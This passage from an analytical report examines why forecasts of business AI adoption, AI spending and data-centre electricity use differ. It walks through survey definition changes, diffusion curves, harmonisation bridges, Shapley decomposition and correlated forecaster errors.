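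The conversion's error is larger than it first appears, because the 7% was from early 2025 and the 17% from November. St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), a shorter account by the same economists, notes that October's narrow rate of 10% would have converted to 45.4%. The conversion predicted that broadening the question would add about 35 points, but the change added 7.

The European survey excludes firms with fewer than 10 employees. When Bick and colleagues exclude these firms from the American data too, the prediction falls to 30.0% and the result rises to 19.4%. This reduces the gap by more than a third, from 17 points to 11, though they consider the adjustment modest. The list of technologies in the European survey may account for much of the rest. If listing technologies and asking about a longer period raised the new American rate in the same proportion as in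 the 2023–24 supplement, 19.4% would become about 34%, which is above the prediction. That figure is on the high side, because the European survey asks about current use, not use in the last six months.

The conversion may also have counted some uses of AI twice. A European firm that uses AI only for marketing can report it under marketing. Before November 2025, American firms had only one question to answer, and some that used AI only for marketing probably said yes because they had nowhere else to report it. The American 7% would then already include some of the uses that the conversion was meant to add. The Census Bureau's interviews show that other firms said no, so this can only be part of the reason. Settling the matter would require asking American firms the European questions.

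### A trend fitted across the change

The break in the Census series is easy to miss in a chart or a spreadsheet. Goldschlag gives figures of 4.6% for the beginning of 2024, 10% for September 2025 and 17.3% for November 2025. The first two come from the old question and the third from the new one.

Measured by the old question alone, adoption grew by a factor of 2.2 in 20 months, or about 59% a year. A trend through all three points gives growth by a factor of 3.8 in 22 months, or 106% a year. Starting from 17.3% in November 2025, the two rates lead to very different forecasts.

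| Data used | Growth per year | August 2026 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old question only | 59% | 25% | 44% |
| All three points | 106% | 30% | 73% |

The second forecast was wrong within nine months. By Poleg's figures, about a fifth of the smallest firms used AI in August 2026, and firms with fewer than five employees make up 57% of all firms. Even if every other firm had used AI at the same rate as the largest firms, the national rate would have been only about 26%. The first forecast was probably too high as well. Growth has been slower since the change, with the rate at 19.8% in early May, and percentage growth usually slows as adoption rises.

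It is better to estimate how much of the jump came from the new wording. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fits a trend to responses to the old question alone and finds that adoption grew by 1.2 points a year until August 2024 and 4.4 points a year after that. At the later rate, adoption would have risen by about 0.7 points between September and November 2025, so the new wording accounts for roughly 6.6 of the 7.3 points. Poleg treats the date when growth sped up as exploratory, but the estimate hardly depends on it. Even if growth had been twice as fast, the wording would account for most of the jump.

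A Census Bureau economist told Ramp that changing the wording meant starting again and losing the ability to track growth since 2023. If the Bureau had run both wordings side by side for a few months, as the worker survey did with its two versions, forecasters could have measured directly how much the change shifted the reported adoption rate.

Other series have less obvious breaks. The European survey added AI that generates images, video and audio to its list in 2025, when EU adoption rose from 14% to 20%. That was the second most common type that year, so some of the growth may come from firms the survey would previously have missed. McKinsey draws its adoption rate as one line from 2018 to 2026, but according to a footnote, the definition changed in 2020 and again in 2025, when "has adopted" became "regular use". The rate rose from 78% to 88% that year. The new definition sounds stricter,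 so the change may have hidden some growth.

### Diffusion curves and their ceilings

Growth of 59% a year would take adoption past 100% before the end of the decade, so forecasters who look further ahead usually assume that it follows an S-shaped diffusion curve. New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly as more people see others using them, then slowly again as few potential users remain. The most common version is the logistic curve:

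adoption = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−speed × (time − midpoint))).

The ceiling is the share that will eventually adopt, the midpoint is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and the speed determines how steep the curve is. Far below the ceiling, adoption grows at a nearly constant percentage rate. Early data can therefore show how fast adoption is growing, but they contain very little information about the ceiling.

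The table shows three logistic curves, each with an invented ceiling, that pass through the same two Census figures for the old question, 4.6% in January 2024 and 10% in September 2025.

| Assumed ceiling | January 2024 | November 2024 | September 2025 | September 2027 | September 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 10% | 18% | 24% |
| 50% | 4.6% | 6.9% | 10% | 21% | 39% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 6.8% | 10% | 23% | 55% |

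In November 2024, halfway between the two figures, the curves are less than 0.2 points apart. A survey of 20,000 firms has a sampling error of about that size, so it could not show which curve was right. Two years after the last figure the forecasts are 5 points apart, and after five years they are 31 points apart. Almost all of the difference in 2030 comes from a number the forecaster chose.

A forecaster could instead estimate the ceiling from the data, which takes at least three points. EU firms' adoption was about 8% in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The only logistic curve through these figures has a ceiling of 28%. But the published figures are rounded. If the true values were 8.5%, 13.5% and 20.5%, the ceiling would be about 73%, and if they were 7.5%, 14.5% and 19.5%, it would be about 22%. For 2030, the curves give anything from 22% to 62%. Rounding alone makes the estimate useless,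 and the survey's longer list of technologies in 2025 adds further uncertainty.

The curve also fits past data badly. Extended backwards, the version with a 28% ceiling puts EU adoption below 2% in 2021, when the survey figure was 8%. Adoption was flat until 2023 and then rose sharply, probably because generative AI was in effect a new product. An S-curve describes the spread of one technology, and "AI" in these surveys has covered several.

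The ceiling also depends on the definition. Goldschlag notes that sixty years after a factory installed the first industrial robot, 12% of US manufacturing establishments used robots, compared with 31% of those making vehicles and other transport equipment. Many small workshops may never have a use for a robot. If the same is true of tiny firms and AI, AI's firm-weighted ceiling will be well below its employment-weighted ceiling, and a curve fitted to one can't be used for the other.

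Past technologies can also suggest how fast AI adoption will grow. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same factor every year, so technologies can be compared by that factor. In Goldschlag's figures, 24.6% of US employed adults used computers at work in 1984 and 49.8% did in 1997, which gives a factor of 1.09 a year. Social media went from 5% of adults in 2005 to over 40% in 2010, which gives at least 1.66. The old Census question gives 1.65 for AI, almost the same as social media.

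If AI use grows from 17.3% of firms in November 2025 at the pace computer use did, it will reach 24% in November 2030. At social media's pace, it will reach 73%. The new survey question has not been asked for long enough to show which pace is closer. The rise to 19.8% by early May 2026 implies that the odds of a firm using AI are multiplied by about 1.44 each year, which would bring adoption to 56% in 2030. The rate moved between 17% and 20% that winter and spring, so the May figure could easily have been one percentage point lower, and the same calculation would then give 39%.

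## How can differences of definition be separated from real disagreement?

Harmonisation means restating forecasts on one common definition before comparing or combining them. The gap that remains is the residual disagreement. For example, we can't tell how far the Census Bureau and the executives surveyed by the Atlanta Fed disagree about AI adoption until their figures measure the same thing.

### The procedure

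1. Choose the target quantity: what it covers, where, for which period and in what unit. The purpose of the comparison determines the choice, and none of the forecasts has to match it already.
2. Write down each forecast's scope, unit, period and vintage. Leave a blank where the publisher doesn't give one, because the missing detail may explain part of the gap.
3. Add what a forecast leaves out, remove what the target excludes, and convert units and periods.
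4. Record every step in a bridge table, with the amount and the evidence for it.
5. Report the residual disagreement, as a range if any step relies on an estimate.

In this invented example, we want an October 2026 forecast of worldwide spending on AI servers in calendar year 2027. A firm called Red publishes one, at $700 billion. In April, a firm called Blue forecast $480 billion for servers and storage in the twelve months to June 2027.

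| Step | Blue's forecast | Gap to Red's 700 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 480 | 220 | |
| Remove storage | 460 | 240 | Blue's own figure for storage |
| Change to the calendar year | 540 | 160 | Average of 460 and Blue's 620 for the next fiscal year |
| Update from April to October | 621 | 79 | Other firms raised their forecasts by 10% to 20%, so 15% |

Removing storage widened the gap. An analyst who makes only the adjustments that bring forecasts together will find agreement even when there is none. The evidence is weakest for the last step, because Blue might not have followed the other firms. A 10% update leaves a gap of 106 and a 20% update leaves a gap of 52, so the remaining disagreement is between a quarter and a half of the published gap.

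### The order of the steps

The order of adjustments matters when they multiply, but not when they add or subtract fixed amounts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that East forecasts sales of 10 million AI chips at $20,000 each, or $200 billion. West forecasts 18 million at $40,000 each, or $720 billion. The gap is $520 billion, and an analyst wants to know how much of it comes from the number of chips and how much from the price.

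| Order of changes to East's forecast | Due to chips | Due to price |
|---|---|---|
| Chips first, then price | $160 billion | $360 billion |
| Price first, then chips | $320 billion | $200 billion |

Price explains 69% of the gap if it changes last, and chips explain 62% if they change last. The results differ because of a joint effect of $160 billion (8 million extra chips at an extra $20,000 each), which exists only because both factors changed. A step-by-step bridge assigns this amount to whichever factor changes last.

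Economists also face this problem when they estimate how much marriage between similar people adds to income inequality, according to *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021). Banks face it when they explain why two runs of a loss forecast differ, which is the subject of *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026).

### Taking logarithms

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so taking logs turns the multiplication into an addition:

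ln(West ÷ East) = ln(West's chips ÷ East's chips) + ln(West's price ÷ East's price).

Here, ln 3.6 = ln 1.8 + ln 2, or 1.281 = 0.588 + 0.693. Chips account for 0.588 ÷ 1.281, or 46%, of the gap, and price accounts for 54%. Multiplying these shares by the $520 billion gap gives $239 billion for chips and $281 billion for price. The order in which chips and price are changed no longer matters because there is no joint effect.

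The method works only for products of positive numbers, so *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) includes special rules for factors of zero. The method also doesn't suit a bridge that subtracts smartphones in one step and changes a growth rate in the next.

### Averaging over all orders

The alternative is to calculate each factor's contribution in every possible order and take the average. This is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players in a game. With two factors there are two orders, so chips account for $240 billion, the average of $160 billion and $320 billion, and price accounts for $280 billion. Multiplying the difference in one factor by the average of the other gives the same result. For chips, this is 8 million × $30,000 = $240 billion.

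For k factors, the contribution of factor i is

Σ [ |S|! × (k − |S| − 1)! ÷ k! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ].

S is any set of the factors other than i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in it. v(S) is the forecast made with West's values for the factors in S and East's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of all k! orders in which exactly the factors in S change before i. The contributions always add up to the full gap. Six factors have 720 orders, which a computer can handle easily.

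The Shapley value also works for sums and for mixtures of sums and products, so it can cover a whole bridge table. But it depends on how the analyst divides up the factors. Suppose the doubling in price has two causes, scarcity and better chips, each multiplying it by 1.41. Treating them as separate factors lowers the Shapley value for the number of chips from $240 billion to $235 billion, though neither forecast has changed. The logarithmic split is $239 billion either way. *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026), which uses the Shapley value to explain the growth of services in 76 economies, notes that the values for three factors do not add up to the value of one merged factor.

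*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) objects that an average also hides how much the results vary with the order. A factor that contributes +50 in one order and −50 in the other averages zero, the same as a factor that contributes nothing in either, so it is better to report the range as well. In the East and West example, chips explain 46% of the gap on average, but between 31% and 62% depending on the order.

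The order matters less when forecasts are closer together. IDC's and Gartner's July forecasts of AI server spending in 2030 differ by $228 billion. The baseline accounts for about $100 billion of that gap if the analyst changes the baseline first, and about $110 billion if the analyst changes growth first. The Shapley value and the logarithmic split both give about $104 billion. Whichever method the analyst uses, they have to remove differences in scope first, because two baselines or growth rates can't be compared until they cover the same things.

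### Does harmonisation narrow the spread?

The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) tested harmonisation on estimates of the greenhouse gas emissions that power plants cause from construction to demolition. According to NREL's 2013 fact sheet *Life Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Electricity Generation*, its analysts considered more than 2,100 published studies and kept fewer than 15%. They then adjusted the remaining estimates to cover the same processes and gases and to assume similar plants.

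Warner and Heath (2012), in *Life Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions of Nuclear Electricity Generation*, restated 99 estimates from 27 studies as if every plant ran for 40 years, produced 92% of its maximum output and turned 33% of its heat into electricity. Most of these adjustments are simple proportions. For example, if building a plant adds 4 grams per kilowatt-hour over an assumed life of 30 years, it adds 3 grams over 40. They left an estimate unchanged where the study lacked the details for an adjustment.

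The table shows the results for nuclear power alongside those in *Life Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions of Coal-Fired Electricity Generation*, *Life Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions of Utility-Scale Wind Power* and *Life Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions of Trough and Tower Concentrating Solar Power*. Spread is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates, in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. Some of the later spreads are calculated from published percentages.

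| Technology | Estimates | Spread before | Spread after | Reduction | Shift in median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 164 | 240 | 113 | 53% | 2% |
| Nuclear (light water) | 99 | 23 | 17 | 26% | 8% |
| Wind | 126 | 12 | 10 | 14% | 8% |
| Solar thermal, trough | 19 | 83 | 11 | 87% | 17% |
| Solar thermal, tower | 17 | 20 | 13 | 33% | 38% |

The spread of estimates narrowed for every technology, though by very different amounts. A single assumption often accounted for most of the reduction. For solar troughs, NREL found that using the same figure for the share of electricity generated from sunlight rather than gas cut variability by 80% on its own.

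The adjustments also interact, as with chips and prices. For nuclear power, using a common lifetime reduced the spread by 25% on its own, a common output by 13% and a common efficiency by 6%. All the adjustments together reduced it by only 26%, not the 44% that these three add up to. Adding missing life stages, such as waste storage, made no difference because most studies already covered nearly the same ones. In AI spending, by contrast, scope explains most of the gap, so the nuclear results can't show which adjustment will matter for another quantity.

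Harmonisation narrows the spread of estimates without necessarily reducing their error. Warner and Heath didn't audit the original estimates, and they warn against reading the harmonised range as a set of probabilities. Also, 21 of the 99 estimates they list, including the highest, are variations from one 2006 Australian study by Lenzen and colleagues.

The differences that remain after harmonisation can guide research. In *Harmonization of initial estimates of shale gas life cycle*, the results depended most on how much gas a well will produce and on emissions from clearing liquids out of wells, both of which measurement can settle.

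### Reconciling four figures for AI revenue

The strategy consultant Philipp Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, tried something similar with four figures for 2025. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 US decision-makers and estimated that US businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI. Dubach's own total of AI companies' revenue is about $123 billion. IDC's broader spending guide, not its infrastructure tracker, gives $307 billion. Gartner's total is $1,478 billion, about 40 times Menlo's.

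To get the $123 billion, Dubach listed 68 companies and graded the evidence for each one's AI revenue from A (audited accounts) to F (outside estimates). Dubach then removed all chip sales, because cloud companies' revenue already pays for the chips. To avoid further double counting, Dubach also removed an estimated $11 billion that both Microsoft and OpenAI report, and $7 billion that Anthropic reports along with Amazon or Google. A bridge then connects all four figures, in billions of dollars.

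| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner's total | | 1,478 |
| Phones and PCs | 389 | 1,089 |
| AI services | 282 | 807 |
| AI servers | 268 | 539 |
| Software and other items outside IDC's definition | 232 | 307 (IDC) |
| Resellers' margins, consulting and undisclosed revenue | 184 | 123 (companies' revenue) |
| Revenue with weak evidence | 50.5 | 72.5 |
| Server makers' margins and the cloud company CoreWeave | 9.3 | 63 |
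| Sales outside the US, older AI and consumers | 26 | 37 (Menlo) |

Dubach concludes that the 40-fold spread comes from differences in definition, not measurement errors. The step for phones and PCs supports this conclusion well, because Gartner publishes the amount and IDC's guide excludes those devices. Several later steps support it less well.

The $232 billion is a balancing item, the amount needed to reach IDC's figure. The bridge would therefore close even if its other steps were wrong, and they probably are. It removes all of Gartner's services, although services make up about 24% of IDC's total, roughly $74 billion. Dubach's text puts the services that IDC excludes at about $200 billion, which would raise the balancing item to $314 billion.

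The bridge also has no step to adjust for the time period. Gartner, IDC and Menlo estimate spending in calendar 2025, while Dubach gets $123 billion by annualising recent revenue, some of it from early 2026. Dubach acknowledges that this figure is therefore well above what the companies earned in 2025.

The step for weak evidence removes OpenAI and Anthropic because their revenue is poorly documented, which is not a change of definition. Menlo's $37 billion, however, includes $12.5 billion that businesses spent on access to such companies' models. Menlo also excludes spending on running models on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, while those two companies supply most of the $63 billion. The last step therefore matches the size of Menlo's figure but not its contents, and Dubach calls the match partly coincidental.

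The bridge helps show where the large differences are, though their relative size depends on the scale. In dollars, moving from Gartner to IDC closes 81% of the gap between Gartner and Menlo. On a logarithmic scale it closes 43%, because it divides the total by 4.8 and the later steps divide it by another 8.3. The later steps matter more to someone forecasting sales of AI software to businesses, and the evidence for them is poorer.

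### What can go wrong

Research firms sell their detailed definitions, so Dubach had to reconstruct Gartner's and IDC's from press releases and summaries, and neither firm checked the result. Dubach estimates that better information could move $20 billion to $50 billion between categories. That is small compared with $1,478 billion but as large as Menlo's whole figure.

A conversion factor estimated from one population may not hold for another. For example, the conversion based on European firms' answers predicted a US adoption rate twice as high as the Census Bureau then measured. The more a conversion changes a figure, the more the result depends on whether the two populations are alike. The best protection is to test the conversion on a case with a known answer.

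The harmoniser's choices also affect the result, even with identical data. In an early version of NREL's solar thermal study, *Meta-Analysis of Estimates of Life Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2011), harmonisation raised the median for trough plants by 76%. In the final version a year later, which used the same 36 trough and tower estimates, it lowered the median by 17%. The harmonised median was about 46 grams in the early version and 22 in the final one. Spread fell sharply in both, so a narrow spread did not show that the median was right. In Dubach's case, the $63 billion could become anything from $49 billion to $85 billion under different assumptions about overlapping revenue.

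The effect of leaving out poor studies should be reported separately from the effect of harmonisation. Among the studies that Kamiya and Coroamă graded, dropping the lowest-graded group cuts the highest estimate of data centres' 2023 electricity use from 2,000 TWh to 560 TWh without restating any figures. Screening doesn't affect the comparison of spreads in NREL's table, because both columns describe only the studies that passed it.

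### When to leave two figures as they are

Two figures are better reported side by side, each with its own definition, when they are useful for different questions. The share of firms that use AI matters to a company selling subscriptions to firms, while the share of workers who use it matters to someone studying jobs. Converting one into the other requires knowing how many people use AI inside each firm, and anyone with that data could calculate both shares directly.

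The uncertainty in an adjustment can also be larger than the gap it is supposed to explain. For example, TrendForce may or may not count leases in its forecast of cloud companies' capital spending. Until TrendForce publishes how it treats them, the most accurate report gives its restated $1,280 billion beside the analysts' consensus of $1,100 billion, with a note about leases.

The same applies when a bridge needs a large balancing item. Menlo's $37 billion and Gartner's $1,478 billion are both usable figures. Menlo's covers the AI that US businesses chose to buy, and Gartner's covers worldwide sales of anything with AI in it. Dubach's bridge gives a reasonable idea of why they differ, but it can't be used to convert a revision of Gartner's forecast into a revision of Menlo's.

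## Do the forecasters' errors cancel out?

Once several forecasts cover the same quantity, an analyst can average them so that one forecaster's overestimate may offset another's underestimate. This works only to the extent that the forecasters make different mistakes. Forecasters of AI spending and electricity use often make the same mistakes because they share much of their data.

### The variance of an average

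Each forecast equals the outcome plus an error. Suppose the errors average zero in the long run, every forecaster's error has the same variance σ² (the average squared error), and any two forecasters' errors have correlation r. The correlation is 0 when knowing one forecaster's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 when the errors always match.

The error of an average of n forecasts is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of that sum has n terms of σ², one for each forecaster, and n(n − 1) terms of rσ², one for each forecaster paired with each of the others. Dividing by n² gives

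variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] ÷ n² = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n.

If eight forecasts are independent, r is 0 and their average has an eighth of a single forecast's variance. If r is 0.6, the average has 5.2 ÷ 8, or 65%, of that variance. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so averaging reduces it by only 19%. Averaging these eight forecasts reduces the variance about as much as averaging 8 ÷ 5.2, or about 1.5, independent ones. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

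| Correlation of errors | 2 forecasts are worth | 8 forecasts are worth | 50 forecasts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

However many forecasts an analyst collects, they can't be worth more than 1 ÷ r independent ones.

Correlation also makes the forecasts look more reliable than they are. The expected variance among the forecasts is σ²(1 − r), so at r = 0.6 their standard deviation is only 0.63σ. An analyst who assumed the eight forecasts were independent would divide 0.63σ by √8 and expect the average to be off by about 0.22σ. Its standard error is actually 0.81σ, nearly four times as much.

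The formula leaves out bias, a lasting tendency to be too high or too low. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all forecasters share. In an invented example, every forecaster of a market is on average $100 billion too low, with a standard deviation of $200 billion around that. One forecast has a typical error (the root of the mean squared error) of $224 billion. Averaging eight forecasts reduces the typical error to $190 billion if r = 0.6 and to $122 billion if they are independent. With a thousand independent forecasts, the typical error is still $100 billion.

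### Shared sources

LBNL's forecast of US data centre electricity depends on shipment data from three research companies, Omdia, S&P Global and IDC. If IDC expects too many chips, LBNL's forecast and IDC's own forecast of AI spending will probably both be too high. Using Omdia's data as well helps a little, because Omdia expects many more custom chips than IDC, and LBNL used the difference to set one of its alternative runs. But analysts of this market all learn about production from server makers, chip factories and memory suppliers, so Omdia and IDC partly rely on the same sources.

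This reliance on IDC is older than the AI boom. Mytton and Ashtine's *Sources of data center energy estimates* reviewed 46 publications from 2007 to 2021 that made original estimates of data centre electricity use. Twenty of them (43%) cited IDC and 14 (30%) cited the network equipment maker Cisco. The real overlap is probably larger, because the review covered only the sources each publication cited directly, not where those sources got their numbers.

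BloombergNEF's chip scenario likewise depends on its sister group's sales forecast. Jonathan Koomey, who has long studied the electricity use of computers, thinks electricity forecasts usually start from expected chip sales. On a Latitude Media podcast, he described forecasters as assuming that "NVIDIA's business plan is our growth forecast". If he is right, much of the agreement between electricity forecasts comes from one company's sales expectations.

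Bank analysts also share a source, the companies' own guidance. FactSet found in July 2026 that they had repeatedly raised their estimates of capital spending as the guidance rose. Following guidance would be harmless if it were accurate on average, but lately it has been too low. In February 2025 Alphabet told investors it would spend $75 billion that year, while the analysts' consensus was $58.7 billion, according to S&P Global (2025). A year later Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet planned to double its spending to nearly $185 billion in 2026, which implies that it spent about $92 billion in 2025. The guidance was about a fifth too low and the consensus more than a third too low. Analysts who raised their estimates to match the guidance made a smaller error, but they all made the same one, so averaging their estimates would not reduce it.

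### Herding and incentives

Herding means moving a forecast towards other people's forecasts and away from one's own evidence, usually because being wrong is safer when others are wrong too. It raises r and narrows the spread. It is hard to prove, since forecasters who read the same news will converge without any herding. *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, by Barton for the investment firm Coatue, describes analysts trying to catch up for much of 2025, raising their projections after each company update. That pattern fits analysts following the companies at least as well as it fits analysts following one another. Goldman Sachs has also published forecasts well above the consensus, so not all the banks are herding.

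There is better evidence that incentives matter, at least for electricity. Utilities in the US Southeast profit from building power stations. Several of them have consistently overestimated the growth of peak demand in their ten-year forecasts since at least 2007, according to a paper from ACEEE, a group that promotes energy efficiency. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025) compared forecasts with actual generation for 14 utilities and grid operators that cover about three-quarters of US output, and also found that the forecasts were typically too high from 2009 to 2023.

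Profit may not be the whole explanation. A blackout is worse for a utility than a spare power station, so even an honest planner might publish a forecast above the most likely outcome. The critics also have interests. Nvidia paid for the report by Koomey and colleagues, which found no evidence that data centres had caused explosive national growth in electricity demand. That conclusion suits a company whose chips use the electricity, but the utilities' filings are public, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

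Publicity is another possible motive. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, suspects that forecasters publish the most extreme scenarios mainly to get quoted in the press.

There is less evidence that the research firms selling AI market forecasts exaggerate, although they may have an incentive to, since their customers include companies selling AI. In September 2025, Gartner forecast that AI server spending in 2026 would be $330 billion, and its latest forecast is $528 billion. IDC overestimated 2025 by about 5%. An incentive to exaggerate can't explain why Gartner's earlier forecast was so low, but it may still affect longer-range forecasts, which can't be checked for years.

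### Capital spending: three years too low

Capital spending provides the best test because companies publish audited results. Goldman Sachs found that the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of roughly 20% for the year. According to Vanguard, spending grew by 56% in 2024 and 73% in 2025.

Finviz's *AI Overdrive* reports that the consensus forecast for 2026 spending rose by $127 billion in a single round of company results, reaching $667 billion early in the year. The consensus in January was therefore about $540 billion. In August, Barron's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026) put first-half spending at $330 billion and analysts' estimates for the second half at $469 billion, for a total of $799 billion.

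The table compares each January's consensus with the outcome, in billions of dollars. The consensus figures for 2024 and 2025 apply 20% growth to Vanguard's totals. The last two columns test a correction that multiplies the consensus by the average ratio of outcome to forecast in the earlier years. The multiplier is 1.30 for 2025 and 1.37 for 2026.

| Year | January consensus | Outcome | Too low by | Corrected consensus | Too low by |
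|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 185 | 241 | 23% | | |
| 2025 | 289 | 416 | 30% | 377 | 9% |
| 2026 | 540 | 799 (partly estimated) | 32% | 740 | 7% |

Earlier forecasts were worse. By Barton's figures, the consensus for 2026 was about $314 billion at the start of 2025, less than 40% of the current estimate. In August 2025, according to Morningstar, Wall Street expected Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta to add a combined $50 billion to their spending in 2026. Their guidance now implies an increase at least six times as large.

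Goldman Sachs' analysts came closer by comparing AI with past technology booms. In December 2025 they thought 2026 spending could exceed the consensus by as much as $200 billion, for a total of about $727 billion, 9% below the current estimate. But Fortune (2026) reported in January that they also expected spending growth to slow in 2026. Growth instead rose to about 92%.

These errors are much larger than the differences between forecasters. Four forecasts of 2027 spending from late August to October 2026, for roughly the same five companies, were $1.1 trillion, $1.2 trillion, $1.23 trillion and $1.28 trillion. Their standard deviation is about 6% of their average, while the typical error of the January consensus was 29%. If the 2027 forecasts are that inaccurate, only about a twentieth of the squared error will be specific to individual forecasters, and the rest will be shared. Counting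 the shared bias as part of the correlation, r would be around 0.95, and averaging the four forecasts would barely reduce the error.

### Data centres: too high, then too low

Errors in forecasts of electricity use have changed direction. In the late 1990s, Koomey told UC Santa Barbara, some analysts projected that information technology would use half of US electricity within a decade. The actual share was far lower. A second round of high forecasts followed in the mid-2010s. The most influential was in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015), by the Huawei researchers Andrae and Edler.

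Andrae and Edler began with about 196 TWh for the world's data centres in 2010. For each later year they multiplied electricity use by the growth in data centre traffic, then reduced it for gains in efficiency. They assumed gains of 15% a year in the best case, 10% in the expected case and 5% in the worst. From 2022 they assumed 5% in every case. The expected case reaches 2,967 TWh in 2030, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*. The worst case exceeds 8,000 TWh, which they called "exorbitant" but not totally unrealistic.

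In 2020 Eric Masanet, Koomey and three colleagues published an estimate built up from counts of equipment. It put data centres' electricity use at 194 TWh in 2010, almost exactly Andrae and Edler's starting point, and 205 TWh in 2018, 6% more (Koomey 2020, *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*). Andrae and Edler's expected case implies roughly 500 TWh for 2018.

The forecast underestimated efficiency gains. Traffic rose 11-fold over those eight years while electricity use barely changed, so electricity per unit of traffic fell by about 25% a year. Even the best case had assumed only 15%. Servers became more efficient, and operators ran more work on each one and wasted less power on cooling. A forecaster who expects a 10% annual fall when the true figure is 25% will overestimate electricity per unit of traffic by a factor of more than four after eight years. Andrae and Edler's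 expected case for 2018 electricity use was only about 2.4 times too high because it also underestimated traffic growth.

Andrae has since revised the forecast down, but DatacenterDynamics found the old numbers still circulating out of context. Of the publications Mytton and Ashtine reviewed, 22% cited Andrae's work. Mytton's *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates* traces most of the very high estimates back to the 2015 paper or its successors. Counting each of those estimates as a separate forecast would make one error look like agreement among independent forecasters.

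But the forecasters who corrected this error then made the opposite one. Masanet and colleagues projected that data centres would use about 210 TWh in 2023 if trends continued. Kamiya and Coroamă later estimated that year's use at 300 to 380 TWh, which is 43% to 81% higher. Some of the gap may come from different estimates of earlier years, since nobody metered the total. Still, an analyst who cut every electricity forecast because earlier ones had been too high would have made the 2023 forecast worse.

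Recent forecasts of US capacity have also been too low. Capacity at the end of 2025 was 16% above BloombergNEF's forecast. Utility Dive reports that almost every region finished the year ahead of forecast, and that Texas had 8.9 GW against a forecast of 7.4 GW. BloombergNEF raised its forecast for 2035 from about 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW in December and 194 GW in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*. BloombergNEF adds that most other public forecasts of US capacity also rose over the past year, as one would expect if the forecasters' errors are correlated. The new figures for 2035 could be too high, so we don't yet know whether the old ones were too low.

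LBNL erred in the other direction. Smith and colleagues now put US data centre electricity use in 2024 at 192 TWh, at the low end of the range the laboratory published in December 2024. They cite a downward revision to reported AI chip shipments for 2023 and 2024, and new assumptions about the power servers use when running trained models. Other forecasts that relied on the earlier shipment data would also have been too high. LBNL's new figure for 2024 is also modelled, so a further revision could change the size of the error.

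LBNL's overestimate and BloombergNEF's underestimate are compatible, because operators can build more capacity and use less electricity than expected if their load factor is low enough. The next error in capacity forecasts may also be an overestimate. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) projects that only about 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years will open on time.

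### AI adoption: small errors in both directions

The Census Bureau's survey asks firms whether they expect to use AI in six months, and its later results test those forecasts. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper by Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels, economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares the two for 2023 to 2026. It found that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then faster, and lately close to expectations.

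In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. Because fewer than 5% of firms used AI then, the forecast was only about half a percentage point too high. With thousands of firms answering, abandoned projects at some firms offset unplanned ones at others, but the errors caused by firms' shared optimism don't cancel out.

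Firms' expectations did anticipate the turning point. Goldschlag noticed that the share of firms planning to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still on its old trend. Growth in use then sped up at the beginning of 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that at the start of 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and that adoption at the end of June was in line with those plans.

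In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Firms in finance and in professional services still expected less growth than occurred. But CRE Daily's *AI Adoption Slows, Concentrates in US Knowledge Sectors* reports an analysis of the same survey by the office company WeWork, which found that use rose from 17.7% in January 2026 to 21.7% in July, 0.7 points less than firms had expected. Errors of a point or less in opposite directions are too small to show that firms tend to predict too high or too low.

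The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that firms' expectations were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, with much larger errors in some industries than in others. A 2-point error is more serious when 5% of firms use AI than when 20% do. Expectations from the summer of 2025 can't be tested fairly because the Census Bureau changed its question that November.

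### Is a correction for past errors justified?

Correcting a forecast for past bias assumes that the next error will resemble earlier ones. There is some reason to expect this for capital spending. The consensus has been too low three years running, and a correction based only on earlier years would have worked well in 2025 and 2026. A likely cause also remains, since analysts follow company guidance and companies have yet to give figures for most of 2027.

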